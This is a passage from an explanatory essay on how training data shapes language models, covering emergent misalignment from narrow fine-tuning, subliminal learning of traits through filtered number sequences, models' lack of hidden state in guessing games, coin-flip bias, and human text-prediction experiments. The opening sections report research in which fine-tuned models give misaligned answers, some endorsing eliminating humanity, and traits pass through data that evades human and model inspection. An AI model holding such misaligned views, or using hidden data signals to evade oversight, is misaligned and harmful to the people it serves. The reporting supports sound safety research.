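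Later experiments showed that the effect isn't specific to code or to GPT-4o. Other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises findings from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, where the effect appeared whether training changed all the parameters or only a very small set of added ones. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it can't just be a side effect of earlier post-training. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task, which makes it harder to tell hostile answers from ordinary insecure code.

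The rate of misaligned answers varied widely even with the same type of data. It was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and almost zero for weaker models. Asking GPT-4o to answer in a code-like format raised the rate. In models fine-tuned on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, the effect was strongest when the test questions imitated the format of the training data. A forecaster who knew that a dataset could cause misalignment would still have had trouble predicting how often it would appear or which prompts would produce it.

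These rates also aren't estimates of how a fine-tuned assistant would behave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions, a language model judged the answers, and most of the datasets were at least partly machine-written.

### Owls in number sequences

The sequences from the "evil" model often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which a careful reader might have noticed. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which readers found no such clues.

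In the simplest experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They then had this "teacher" continue sequences of three-digit numbers and kept only the outputs made up of numbers, spaces and basic punctuation. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of these. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

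Cloud and colleagues found that the same procedure worked for all ten animals and trees they tried in this experiment. How often the student chose the target animal didn't rise in the same way when the numbers came from a teacher with no stated preference or a different favourite. So training on numbers alone can't explain the result. They call this effect subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with misalignment. Their teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code from the previous experiments, and they removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations:

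| Source of the student's training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0% |
| Numbers from teachers trained on secure or requested insecure code | under 1% |
| Numbers from the misaligned teacher | about 10% |
| Worked mathematics solutions from the misaligned teacher | about 8% |

For the bottom row, the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and used another model to remove any that seemed harmful or misleading. This filter discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The remaining ones looked harmless, yet some of the student's answers endorsed eliminating humanity.

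A person who read these datasets would have predicted that the student would get better at continuing number sequences or solving school mathematics. The researchers looked for hidden references to the traits by inspecting the most frequent outputs themselves and by asking a language model to find them, but neither method worked reliably. When they put the number data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model showed no new preference.

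The trait seldom passed between different kinds of model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said began from the same initial parameters. This pattern suggests that the numbers did not carry a meaning that any model could decode.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any data, its parameters can't move against the teacher's step, and except in a special case they move partly in the same direction. The student therefore also gets closer to the teacher's goal.

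A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows why. Its tendency to write a certain digit is u + v, and its tendency to name owls is v. Training the teacher to name owls more often raises v by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write the digit by 0.1. The student is trained only on the teacher's digits. Since u and v affect the digit equally, training raises each by 0.05, at which point the student's tendency to write the digit matches the teacher's. The student now names owls more often, even though none of its training text mentioned them. If the student's tendency to write the digit were u − v instead, training on the same digits would raise u and lower v, and the student would name owls less often.

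The theorem covers only a single small step, so it doesn't determine how large the effect will be after thousands of steps. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on one training method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, the student's preference for wolves was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 32 and declined at higher ranks. When they trained all the parameters instead, subliminal learning disappeared.

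The effect also depended on the system prompt, the short instruction that precedes a conversation. This table shows how often students trained at rank 32 named wolves, with different system prompts in training and testing. The model's original rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
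| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The strong preferences appeared only when the test used the same named assistant as the training. Someone who tested the bottom-row student with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves.

These results make subliminal learning look more fragile than the original experiments did, at least in open models. But Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the strongest cases, which were OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues trained through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses, so it is unclear whether the larger effects in those models also depend on LoRA.

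### Forecasting the change before training

In these experiments, changing the teacher changes the student's favourite animal, so the cause must be in the numbers. But counting the words, topics or opinions in the dataset would not reveal it. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), whose work Nief and colleagues build on, traced the signal to the tokens at which the teacher and the student would make different predictions. The effect vanished when they excluded those tokens from training. Finding such tokens requires the models as well as the text.

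The same numbers can also have different effects depending on the student, the training method and the system prompt. Knowing where a dataset came from can therefore be more informative than reading it. Someone who knew that a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for owls had written the numbers, and that another copy would train on them, could now probably guess the result.

Developers may be able to forecast such changes by looking at how a model processes the data. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identifies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Betley and colleagues cite it as evidence that adding or subtracting such a vector, during training or afterwards, changes the amount of emergent misalignment. A developer could therefore use these vectors to screen a proposed fine-tuning set, by running it through the model before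 training and measuring how strongly the model's activity points towards an unwanted trait.

Controlling a trait with a vector doesn't by itself show that the vector can predict how a dataset will change that trait. The approach also requires access to the model's internals and a list of traits to look for. A developer who hadn't thought of owls would have had no reason to check for them. Number sequences are a hard test because the signal in them may be visible only in comparison with the teacher.

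Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use these recordings to predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be after the fine-tuning. This worked with recordings from either the pretrained model or the assistant built on it.

This suggests that a model's existing tendencies partly determine where misalignment will show up. But the forecast uses only the model and the questions, not the fine-tuning data, so it can't distinguish insecure code that the user asked for from insecure code that the user didn't ask for. Betley and colleagues found that only the unrequested insecure code caused broad misalignment.

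Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the test questions, which may be how what a model learns from one narrow task spreads to others. Measuring this overlap requires the fine-tuned model, so developers can use it to help explain a change in behaviour but not to predict one before training.

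## How people and models differ in producing sequences

However training changes a model's probabilities, a program still draws each reply one token at a time, and only the text so far carries over from one step to the next. The program stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from that text.

A person answering a question has aims, memories and often a rough idea of where the sentence is going, and their words reveal only part of this. Two people who have said the same words so far may continue differently because they have different things in mind. A model, by contrast, computes the same next-token distribution whenever it is given the same context, so its runs differ only in which token the program happens to draw.

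### Picking a number in secret

A guessing game shows the difference. Someone asks a friend to think of a number from one to ten and keep it secret. The friend picks 4 and says "Ready". From then on, the honest answer to "Is it 7?" is no, no matter what the questioner asks first.

A model can also reply "Ready", but the context contains only the request and that reply, with no chosen number. If the user asks about 7, the model computes a probability for "yes", perhaps 0.3, and the program draws an answer from that probability. If the user had asked about 4 at the same point, the answer might also have been "yes".

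*LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the game to test 17 models. If an honest person plays many times, the shares of games in which they would say yes to each number from one to ten must add up to 1, because exactly one number is right in each game. The researchers gave each model a conversation in which the assistant had already confirmed that it had a number in mind, then asked it about each number 200 times. Seven models answered "no" all 2,000 times, and four others did so almost every time. When a model did answer "yes", the number was often seven, which people also tend to favour.

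A few models had totals close to 1, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.98) and one version of GPT-4o (1.085), but this isn't good evidence that they had chosen a number. A model with an independent 10% chance of saying yes to each number would also have a total of 1. If it were asked about a different number in each of ten copies of a conversation, it would say yes in exactly one copy only 39% of the time. GPT-4o's total was 2.18 for the range one to three and 0.08 for one to twenty, so its result for one to ten looks like a coincidence.

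*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that does compare copies of the same conversation. The model plays the host in Hangman, who picks a secret word while the other player guesses letters. Partway through the game, the researchers split the conversation into copies. In the first copy they ask for the word, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular word that fits all the letters so far. A consistent host would confirm only the word it revealed in the first copy. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, as did systems that store and retrieve facts from earlier in a conversation.

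The researchers also offer a proof that such failures are unavoidable. Suppose the visible letters are "c_t", so that the word could be "cat" or "cot", and the player guesses "a". The right reply depends on the word, but a model whose only input is the conversation gives each reply the same probability whichever word is the secret, so it can't be certain to reply correctly in both cases. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always used "cat" would be consistent, but anyone could learn its secret by playing once.

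A model that has not stored a secret choice can stay consistent only by checking each answer against its earlier ones. Huang and colleagues had models imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in all 200. The contradictions came most often after 30 to 40 questions for GPT-4o and after 20 to 30 for GPT-4o mini.

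*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same thing in the game of twenty questions. The model in effect keeps every object that fits the answers so far, without ever settling on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object that also fits may appear. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it with a party game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. People can play as a model does only if they decide to, and in Wheeler's version the players secretly agree not to choose a word, so each answer only has to be compatible with the earlier ones.

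The difference also matters outside games. Baldelli and colleagues tested models playing a patient with a hidden illness, an exercise for medical students. A student could ask sensible questions and reach a diagnosis even though there was never a particular illness to find.

### Hidden notes and internal plans

A reasoning model could write "I'll take 4" in its hidden reasoning before it replies "Ready". The rest of the reply would then depend on that text, because it is part of the context. But Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns, so the number is gone by the next question. They observed the failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5. In the test by Huang and colleagues, reasoning models couldn't write down a number before confirming, because the researchers wrote the assistant's confirmation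 themselves.

When Baldelli and colleagues gave models private notes that the software returned to them at every turn, the models could keep a secret. Whether a model has "picked" a number therefore depends on the software around it as well as on the model. The operator can read the notes, but a user who can't see them is missing part of the context and is in much the same position as someone playing against a person.

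Models can also prepare for later words without writing anything down, even though they draw one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of an Anthropic model as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, its activity represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

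The model computes a plan of this kind from the context, so the plan isn't private in the way a person's number is. Another run from the same context would produce the same plan. A model might internally choose seven when it writes "Ready", but it would then choose seven every time it reached that point with the same text.

### Predicting an author and being one

An author's private state also makes text hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue against the view that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

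His main example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. An author can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting this line gets the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to give "89" a high probability. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

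Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A scientific paper reports results that its authors got from an experiment, but a model has to predict them from the preceding text. A person may spend hours writing a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but predicting the next one would require detailed knowledge of that person. Predicting every author well is therefore harder than being any one of them, and the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if a system trained on such a different task ended up thinking as people do.

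One commenter on the post agreed that the task doesn't limit models to human ability, but replied that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards in principle. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn little about their abilities from the fact that the task is impossible. Lists of large primes are presumably rare in the training text, so failing to predict them would hardly raise the average loss, and training would put almost no pressure on the model to learn factoring, even if it could. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that being a human isn't enough to solve the model's task. That claim refutes the view he was attacking, but it doesn't help forecast what a particular model will be able to do.

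The title also makes a claim about what the models are. Models are trained to predict, but it doesn't follow that they are only predictors. Another commenter, like Shanahan, distinguished the model from the loop around it. On this view, the model predicts, but the loop produces text much as a simulation would.

A third comment uses hashes to explain how training for prediction can produce a different result from training for imitation. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from a text. Computing it is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. If a web page gives the hash first and then the text, its author must have had the text before writing the hash. An imitator could do the same by silently choosing a text, computing its hash and then writing both. A language model would instead write a random string and then an unrelated text.

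Training loss discourages a model from choosing its own text and predicting that text's hash, unless the author's text is easy to guess. The hash in a training document comes from the author's text, so choosing a different text doesn't help predict it. Hashes commonly use 16 characters, all about equally frequent. A model that gives each character the same probability has a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats per character. If it instead chose its own text and gave 90% probability to the next character of that text's hash, it would be right only one time in sixteen, and its loss would be about 4.70 nats per character.

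The number game probably has the same explanation. When somebody in the training text is thinking of a number, the number usually doesn't appear in the text until they reveal it. So a model that spreads its probability over the possible numbers will predict such conversations better than one that picks a number and sticks to it.

### Alexander's levels of description

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also separates the training task from the trained system. He argues that people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors confuse two levels of description.

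Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone working out a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds a level between evolution and that person's thoughts. The neuroscientific theory of predictive coding holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. He considers this a close but inexact analogue of pretraining. If learning by prediction makes a model a mere predictor, it makes a person one too. A description of how either does a calculation would include more than predicting what comes next.

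He gives the example of Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Even in this very literal case of next-token prediction, the researchers found a geometric mechanism rather than a table of which tokens tend to precede a line break. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the curve. The training task produced this mechanism, but nobody could have worked it out from the task alone.

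This is a good reply to the argument that models can't reason because of the task they were trained on. It doesn't support the claim that models reason as people do, and Alexander allows that differences between the algorithms could be important. His comparison also depends on predictive coding being broadly right. Even if it is, people and models still differ in the number game, because a person remembers the number from one question to the next, while a model without notes has only the conversation.

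### Random numbers and coin flips

People find it hard to produce random sequences. The program that runs a language model contains a random number generator, but drawing at random simulates a fair coin only if the model assigns "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities.

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models to flip one or twenty fair coins. The table gives the share of heads at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The figure for people comes from earlier psychological studies of imagined sequences.

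| | Single flip | First of twenty flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| People | | about 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 100% | 100% |

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, but it can't remove a strong bias. At temperature 1.5, odds of 999 to 1 become 999^(1/1.5) to 1, or about 100 to 1. Llama 3 still gave heads in 97% of single flips at temperature 1.5.

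Little in post-training would correct the bias. "Heads" is a good reply to a request for one coin flip, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell that the model always gives it. If "heads" and "tails" earn the same reward, the formula for reward training leaves their relative odds unchanged.

People also switch between heads and tails too often, about 60% of the time compared with 50% for a fair coin. Most of the models switched roughly 70% of the time, even at higher temperatures. That is about five switches in eight flips, where a fair coin averages 3.5. They also avoided long runs of heads or tails, usually more strongly than people do.

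Van Koevering and Kleinberg also fitted a formula that predicts the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the best forecast is always 50%, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. The lowest error in earlier research on sequences made up by people was slightly above 0.24, so people are only a little more predictable than a fair coin. Most models were more predictable than people. Llama 3 had an error of 0.149, but its successor Llama 3.1 had an error of 0.248, closer to a fair coin than people are. This comparison only covers how a flip depends on the ones before it, and Llama 3.1 still answered heads every time when asked for a single flip.

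Counts from public collections of text suggest that the models did not copy their frequent switching from sequences in the training text. The researchers found hardly any written-out coin flips in these collections. Most strings of the letters H and T came from computer code and similar material, where an H was followed by another H between 62% and 81% of the time. An n-gram predictor would therefore repeat letters too often, unlike the models, which switch too often. The researchers found a similar mismatch when they asked models to assign patients at random to a treatment or a control group. Llama 3.1 switched 80% of the time, although comparable sequences in clinical text switch only about a third of the time.

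The models also didn't seem to be reciting stored sequences. When the researchers gave a model the first few flips of a sequence it had written earlier, the new continuation matched the old one only about half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers think the models have learned a more general idea of what a random sequence looks like. If so, the relevant statistics are about how people think of randomness, and counting letters wouldn't reveal them. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out simpler ones and didn't test it directly. Format also mattered, with Llama 3 switching 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters but only 38% when it didn't.

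These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. An earlier experiment suggests part of the problem comes from post-training. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked first-generation LLaMA models for evenly distributed numbers between 0 and 1. The largest models came fairly close if the prompt contained enough examples. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions did worse than its base model. Results were generally better when each number came from a fresh run of the same prompt than when the model wrote a list, in which each number depends on the ones before it.

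### Why people don't write the most probable text

The most probable text under a language model can look unlike human writing, even though the model learned its probabilities from human text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed this by having GPT-2 continue passages from web pages. Searching for the most probable continuation produced dull text that often repeated the same phrase over and over. GPT-2's perplexity was about 1.5 on this text and about 12 on the continuations people had written. Each repeat of a phrase also made the next one more probable.

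Even a perfect model would have a similar problem. Suppose that at every word there is a favourite choice with probability 0.6 and an alternative with probability 0.4. The most probable text of a hundred words uses the favourite every time, and its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any particular text with 60 favourites and 40 alternatives is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10^28 such texts, and together they have a probability of 8%. Someone who writes according to these probabilities will use the alternative about 40 times and will practically never produce the most probable text.

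Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason, that people avoid stating the obvious. That may well be true, and it can explain why human text is hard to predict. But a model that had learned this habit would already give obvious remarks a lower probability, and the calculation holds for any writer who doesn't always make the most probable choice.

Text drawn freely from GPT-2's probabilities was instead less predictable than human writing, with a perplexity of about 23, and often became incoherent, because the model gave a little probability to a great many unsuitable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed top-p sampling, in which the program draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. At 95%, the output's perplexity was about 13, close to that of human text.

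## Estimating the probability of what a person will say

The perplexities in that experiment all measure how well GPT-2 predicted a text, not how likely its human author was to write it. Researchers cannot look up the probability that a person will say something. Nor can they put the same person in exactly the same situation many times and count what they say, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state. Someone who hears a question twice may remember the first time, or be in a different mood. Researchers therefore have to count across different people, or across occasions that are only similar.

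Suppose 100 people complete the sentence "For breakfast I had" with one word, and 60 of them say "toast". Each person might have a 0.6 probability of saying "toast". Or 60 of them might eat toast every day and have a probability of 1, while the other 40 have a probability of 0. We can't distinguish these cases from one answer per person. The 60% also depends on who the 100 people are. Schoolchildren in Japan would presumably give a different figure. Each person belongs to many groups, and none is obviously the right one for estimating that person's probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

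### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded in 1969 that it is "entirely useless" to speak of a sentence's probability, whatever probability is taken to mean. He was criticising the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had described a language as a complex of dispositions to speak. Chomsky took this to mean a set of probabilities for utterances in definable circumstances. But almost any particular sentence is so improbable that observation can't distinguish an English speaker's probability of saying it from their probability of saying a given Japanese sentence.

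He had also argued that probability can't explain grammar. His examples were "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but he gave both a probability of zero because nobody had said either before. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, replies that it is a mistake to infer zero probability from the fact that a sentence has never been observed. A model can estimate the probability of a new sentence from smaller or more general patterns, as with the sentence about the pond full of Diet Coke. Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), had already defended the use of probability in linguistics.

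Jon Sprouse and colleagues, who side with Chomsky on grammar, concede that his argument fails for these two sentences. When they multiplied the probabilities of the three-word sequences in each, the reversed sentence was about 38 times less probable. They still deny that a theory of grammar could be based on such probabilities. Speakers reject the reversed sentence, read it aloud in a flat voice, like a list, and find it hard to remember even after several repetitions.

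Manning also lists the objection that probabilities mix knowledge of the world with knowledge of language. For example, "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", but not for any linguistic reason. This mixing is a defect in a theory of grammar but an advantage for predicting what a person will say.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that new sentences must have a probability of zero, but it doesn't provide the quantity Chomsky was asking about. The factor of 38 depends on the model and its training text, so another model would give a different factor. Neither factor is the probability that Chomsky, or anyone else, will say the sentence. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig, a computer scientist who defends statistical models, lists Chomsky's related objection that people start from a meaning instead of looking up each word in a table of probabilities.

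The objection is also weaker for short continuations than for whole sentences. Nearly every English speaker would complete "Twinkle, twinkle, little" with "star", and a researcher can check this by asking a few dozen of them. In all the methods researchers have developed, people supply a single letter, word or token in a given context.

### Guessing letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. They guessed each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the person guessing needed one guess for 79 characters, two for 8, and more than five for another 8.

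Shannon used the numbers of guesses to estimate the entropy of English, the average uncertainty about the next character. He measured it in bits, the unit that results from taking logarithms to base 2. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, or 0.69 nats. If q_i is the share of characters that the player finds on guess i, the entropy lies between these two bounds:

Σ i × (q_i − q_{i+1}) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i × log₂ q_i

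To see why there are two bounds, suppose a player is right on the first guess 70% of the time, on the second 20% and on the third 10%. Very different texts could produce these shares:

| Contexts in the text | Possible next characters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | three, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.16 bits |
| 50% of contexts | one | |
| 20% of contexts | two, equally likely | 0.68 bits on average |
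| 30% of contexts | three, equally likely | |

The player is always fairly unsure in the first text, while in the second the player is certain half of the time and can only guess at random otherwise. The numbers of guesses are the same in both, because a guess doesn't record how confident the player was. Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes, provided the player always guesses characters in order of their true probability. The upper bound holds even if the player doesn't.

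His main data came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson by Dumas Malone. When the player knew about 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. That is like choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely characters. Estimates based only on the frequencies of single characters gave 4.03 bits, pairs gave 3.32 and triples gave 3.1, so the player was using much more than counts of short sequences.

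Shannon calculated the bounds from guesses for only 100 characters. He smoothed the frequencies first, which affects the bounds. From the same data, Matt Mahoney calculated an upper bound of 1.24 bits without smoothing and 1.43 bits with his own smoothing method. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, who objected that the passages were much too short and that no text can represent English as a whole. Shannon noted that players usually did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

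Even with perfect data, the game would measure how well one reader can predict Malone's prose, not the probability that the reader or Malone would write the passage.

Shannon also faced the problem that a person can't be copied. The list of guess numbers contains all the information in the original text, but only someone who makes exactly the same guesses in the same order could turn it back into the text. He wrote that this would take a twin of the player who was mathematically, not just biologically, identical. A second copy of a language model comes close to being such a twin.

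### Betting on letters

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had players bet on the next character, which also reveals how confident they are. A player starts with one unit of money and divides it among the 27 characters. The bet on the correct character pays 27 times the stake, the player loses the other bets, and the result becomes the capital for the next character. If b_1, b_2 and so on are the shares of capital that the player placed on the correct characters, the capital after n characters is

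S_n = 27^n × b_1 × b_2 × … × b_n

and the estimate of the entropy is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S_n = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ b_i

The right-hand side is the loss of a language model, in bits, with the player's bets in place of the model's probabilities. A player who always bets half of their money on the correct character multiplies their money by 13.5 each time and has a loss of 1 bit. Over a long text, a player's money grows fastest if the bets match the true probabilities, for the same reason that a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match them.

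Twelve players bet on 75 characters from the same biography. According to Teahan and Cleary, the individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. This difference accumulates over the passage, so the best player's bets imply a probability for the whole passage that is 2^(0.61 × 75), or about 60 trillion, times higher than the worst player's. A weighted average of all the players' bets gave 1.25 bits per character, which makes the passage eight times more probable than the best player's bets did. The probability of these 75 characters therefore depends greatly on who is betting and how the bets are combined. Cover and King warned that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy.

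Bets measure confidence only if people bet sensibly. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* objects that people overrate unlikely letters when they bet. This would raise their loss even if they expected the text just as much.

Computer programs were already close to these players in the 1990s. Teahan and Cleary used a program that predicts each character by counting which characters have followed the previous few, and trained it on Malone's other volumes on Jefferson. Its loss on Cover and King's passage was 1.73 bits per character, within the range of the individual players.

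### Cloze tests

In Shannon's and in Cover and King's games, people predict what somebody else wrote. A cloze test comes closer to measuring what people would say. Participants see an incomplete sentence and supply a word. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who give it. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers in one large collection were, in order, "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp".

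That collection, by Peelle and colleagues (2020), has at least 100 answers for each of 3,085 sentences, which is a lot for the field. But with 100 answers, any word that someone gives has a measured probability of at least 1%. If a word's true probability is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that nobody gives it, and if one person does, its measured probability is ten times too high. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) give the example of "I purchased a", which someone might complete with "banana" or, much less probably, "cassowary". They estimate that comparing two improbable words reliably could take many millions of participants.

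The probability of a longer text is even harder to estimate. If one person in five would choose each word of a ten-word sentence, given the words before it, the sentence has a probability of 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. A researcher could test each word separately and multiply the estimated probabilities, but a single word that no participant gave would make the product zero.

The instructions also matter, because guessing the missing word is a different task from simply continuing the sentence, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. If everyone thought "nest" had a 40% chance and every other word had less, and everyone wrote down their best guess, the cloze probability of "nest" would be 100%.

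Cloze research also has to pool answers from different people. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) point out in *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* that researchers usually assume, without saying so, that every participant draws an answer at random from the same distribution. The breakfast example shows how wrong this assumption could be.

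### People against models at predicting tokens

People write more coherently than GPT-2, so they might still be expected to predict text better than a small model. A commonly cited 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 to a study in which people only rated how humanlike sentences were. The earlier researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of early models, then extended it far beyond them to the rating of human text.

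Shlegeris and colleagues used two games to measure people's predictions. In the first, 60 people read random web text one token at a time and guessed each next token. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

The models had trained on this task and the people hadn't, but a few hours of practice doesn't help people much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and were right only 26% to 32% of the time. Five hours is very little compared with a model's training, though. The researchers think some people could beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones. Tokens are also unfamiliar units for people. When the researchers kept only tokens that are whole words,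 the gap between people and models became considerably smaller, but they couldn't tell whether unfamiliar tokens were the reason.

The second game estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers asked for comparisons. A player saw a passage and two tokens, one of which had really come next, and chose one of eleven levels of confidence from 1% to 99%. An answer of 80% means that the player considers one token four times as likely as the other. From such ratios, the researchers can recover the probability h of the true token y:

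h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)], where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, including y

If the true token is "nest", and a player thinks "hive" is twice as likely as "nest", "wasp" is half as likely, and every other token is impossible, then h("nest") = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

The full sum would take some 50,000 comparisons per passage. The researchers instead drew around ten comparison tokens from the smallest GPT-2, which mostly picks tokens that contribute a lot to the sum, and divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability for that token to correct for the selection. But a player who thought GPT-2's choices were as good as the real text would then have got the highest expected score by saying 50% every time, regardless of the ratio they believed in. The researchers therefore weighted the scores so that players would get the highest expected score by reporting the ratio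 they believed in, whatever they thought of GPT-2.

Of the 54 people who took part, 19 answered all 40 questions in one set and 11 answered all 80 in another, a total of 1,640 comparisons. The players' estimated perplexity was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2. Drawing so few comparison tokens makes any perplexity estimate too low, which favours the players, so this error can't explain their higher perplexity. Poor calibration could explain part of it, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and none could express more than 99% confidence. The method also assumes that all players have the same distribution after a given passage. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people's perplexity is high, but don't claim to have measured it precisely.

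People can predict text worse than GPT-2 and still write better, because a writer needs only one good continuation.

### How model probabilities compare with cloze answers

Even if models predict web text better than people do, their probabilities can be a poor estimate of what a group of people would say. Jacobs and colleagues compared models' probabilities with people's answers on the 3,085 sentences from Peelle and colleagues, using GPT-2, Pythia models and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text. Most of the models gave people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model also ranked common answers too low and rare ones too high, and its top choice was the most common human answer only 28% of the time.

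Part of this mismatch may come from the cloze data. Suppose 200 different words each have a probability of 0.1% after some sentence. Their combined probability is 20%, so about 20 of 100 participants will give one of them, and they will mostly give different words. Each word given once then has a measured probability of 1%, and a model that correctly gives it 0.1% appears to be wrong by a factor of ten.

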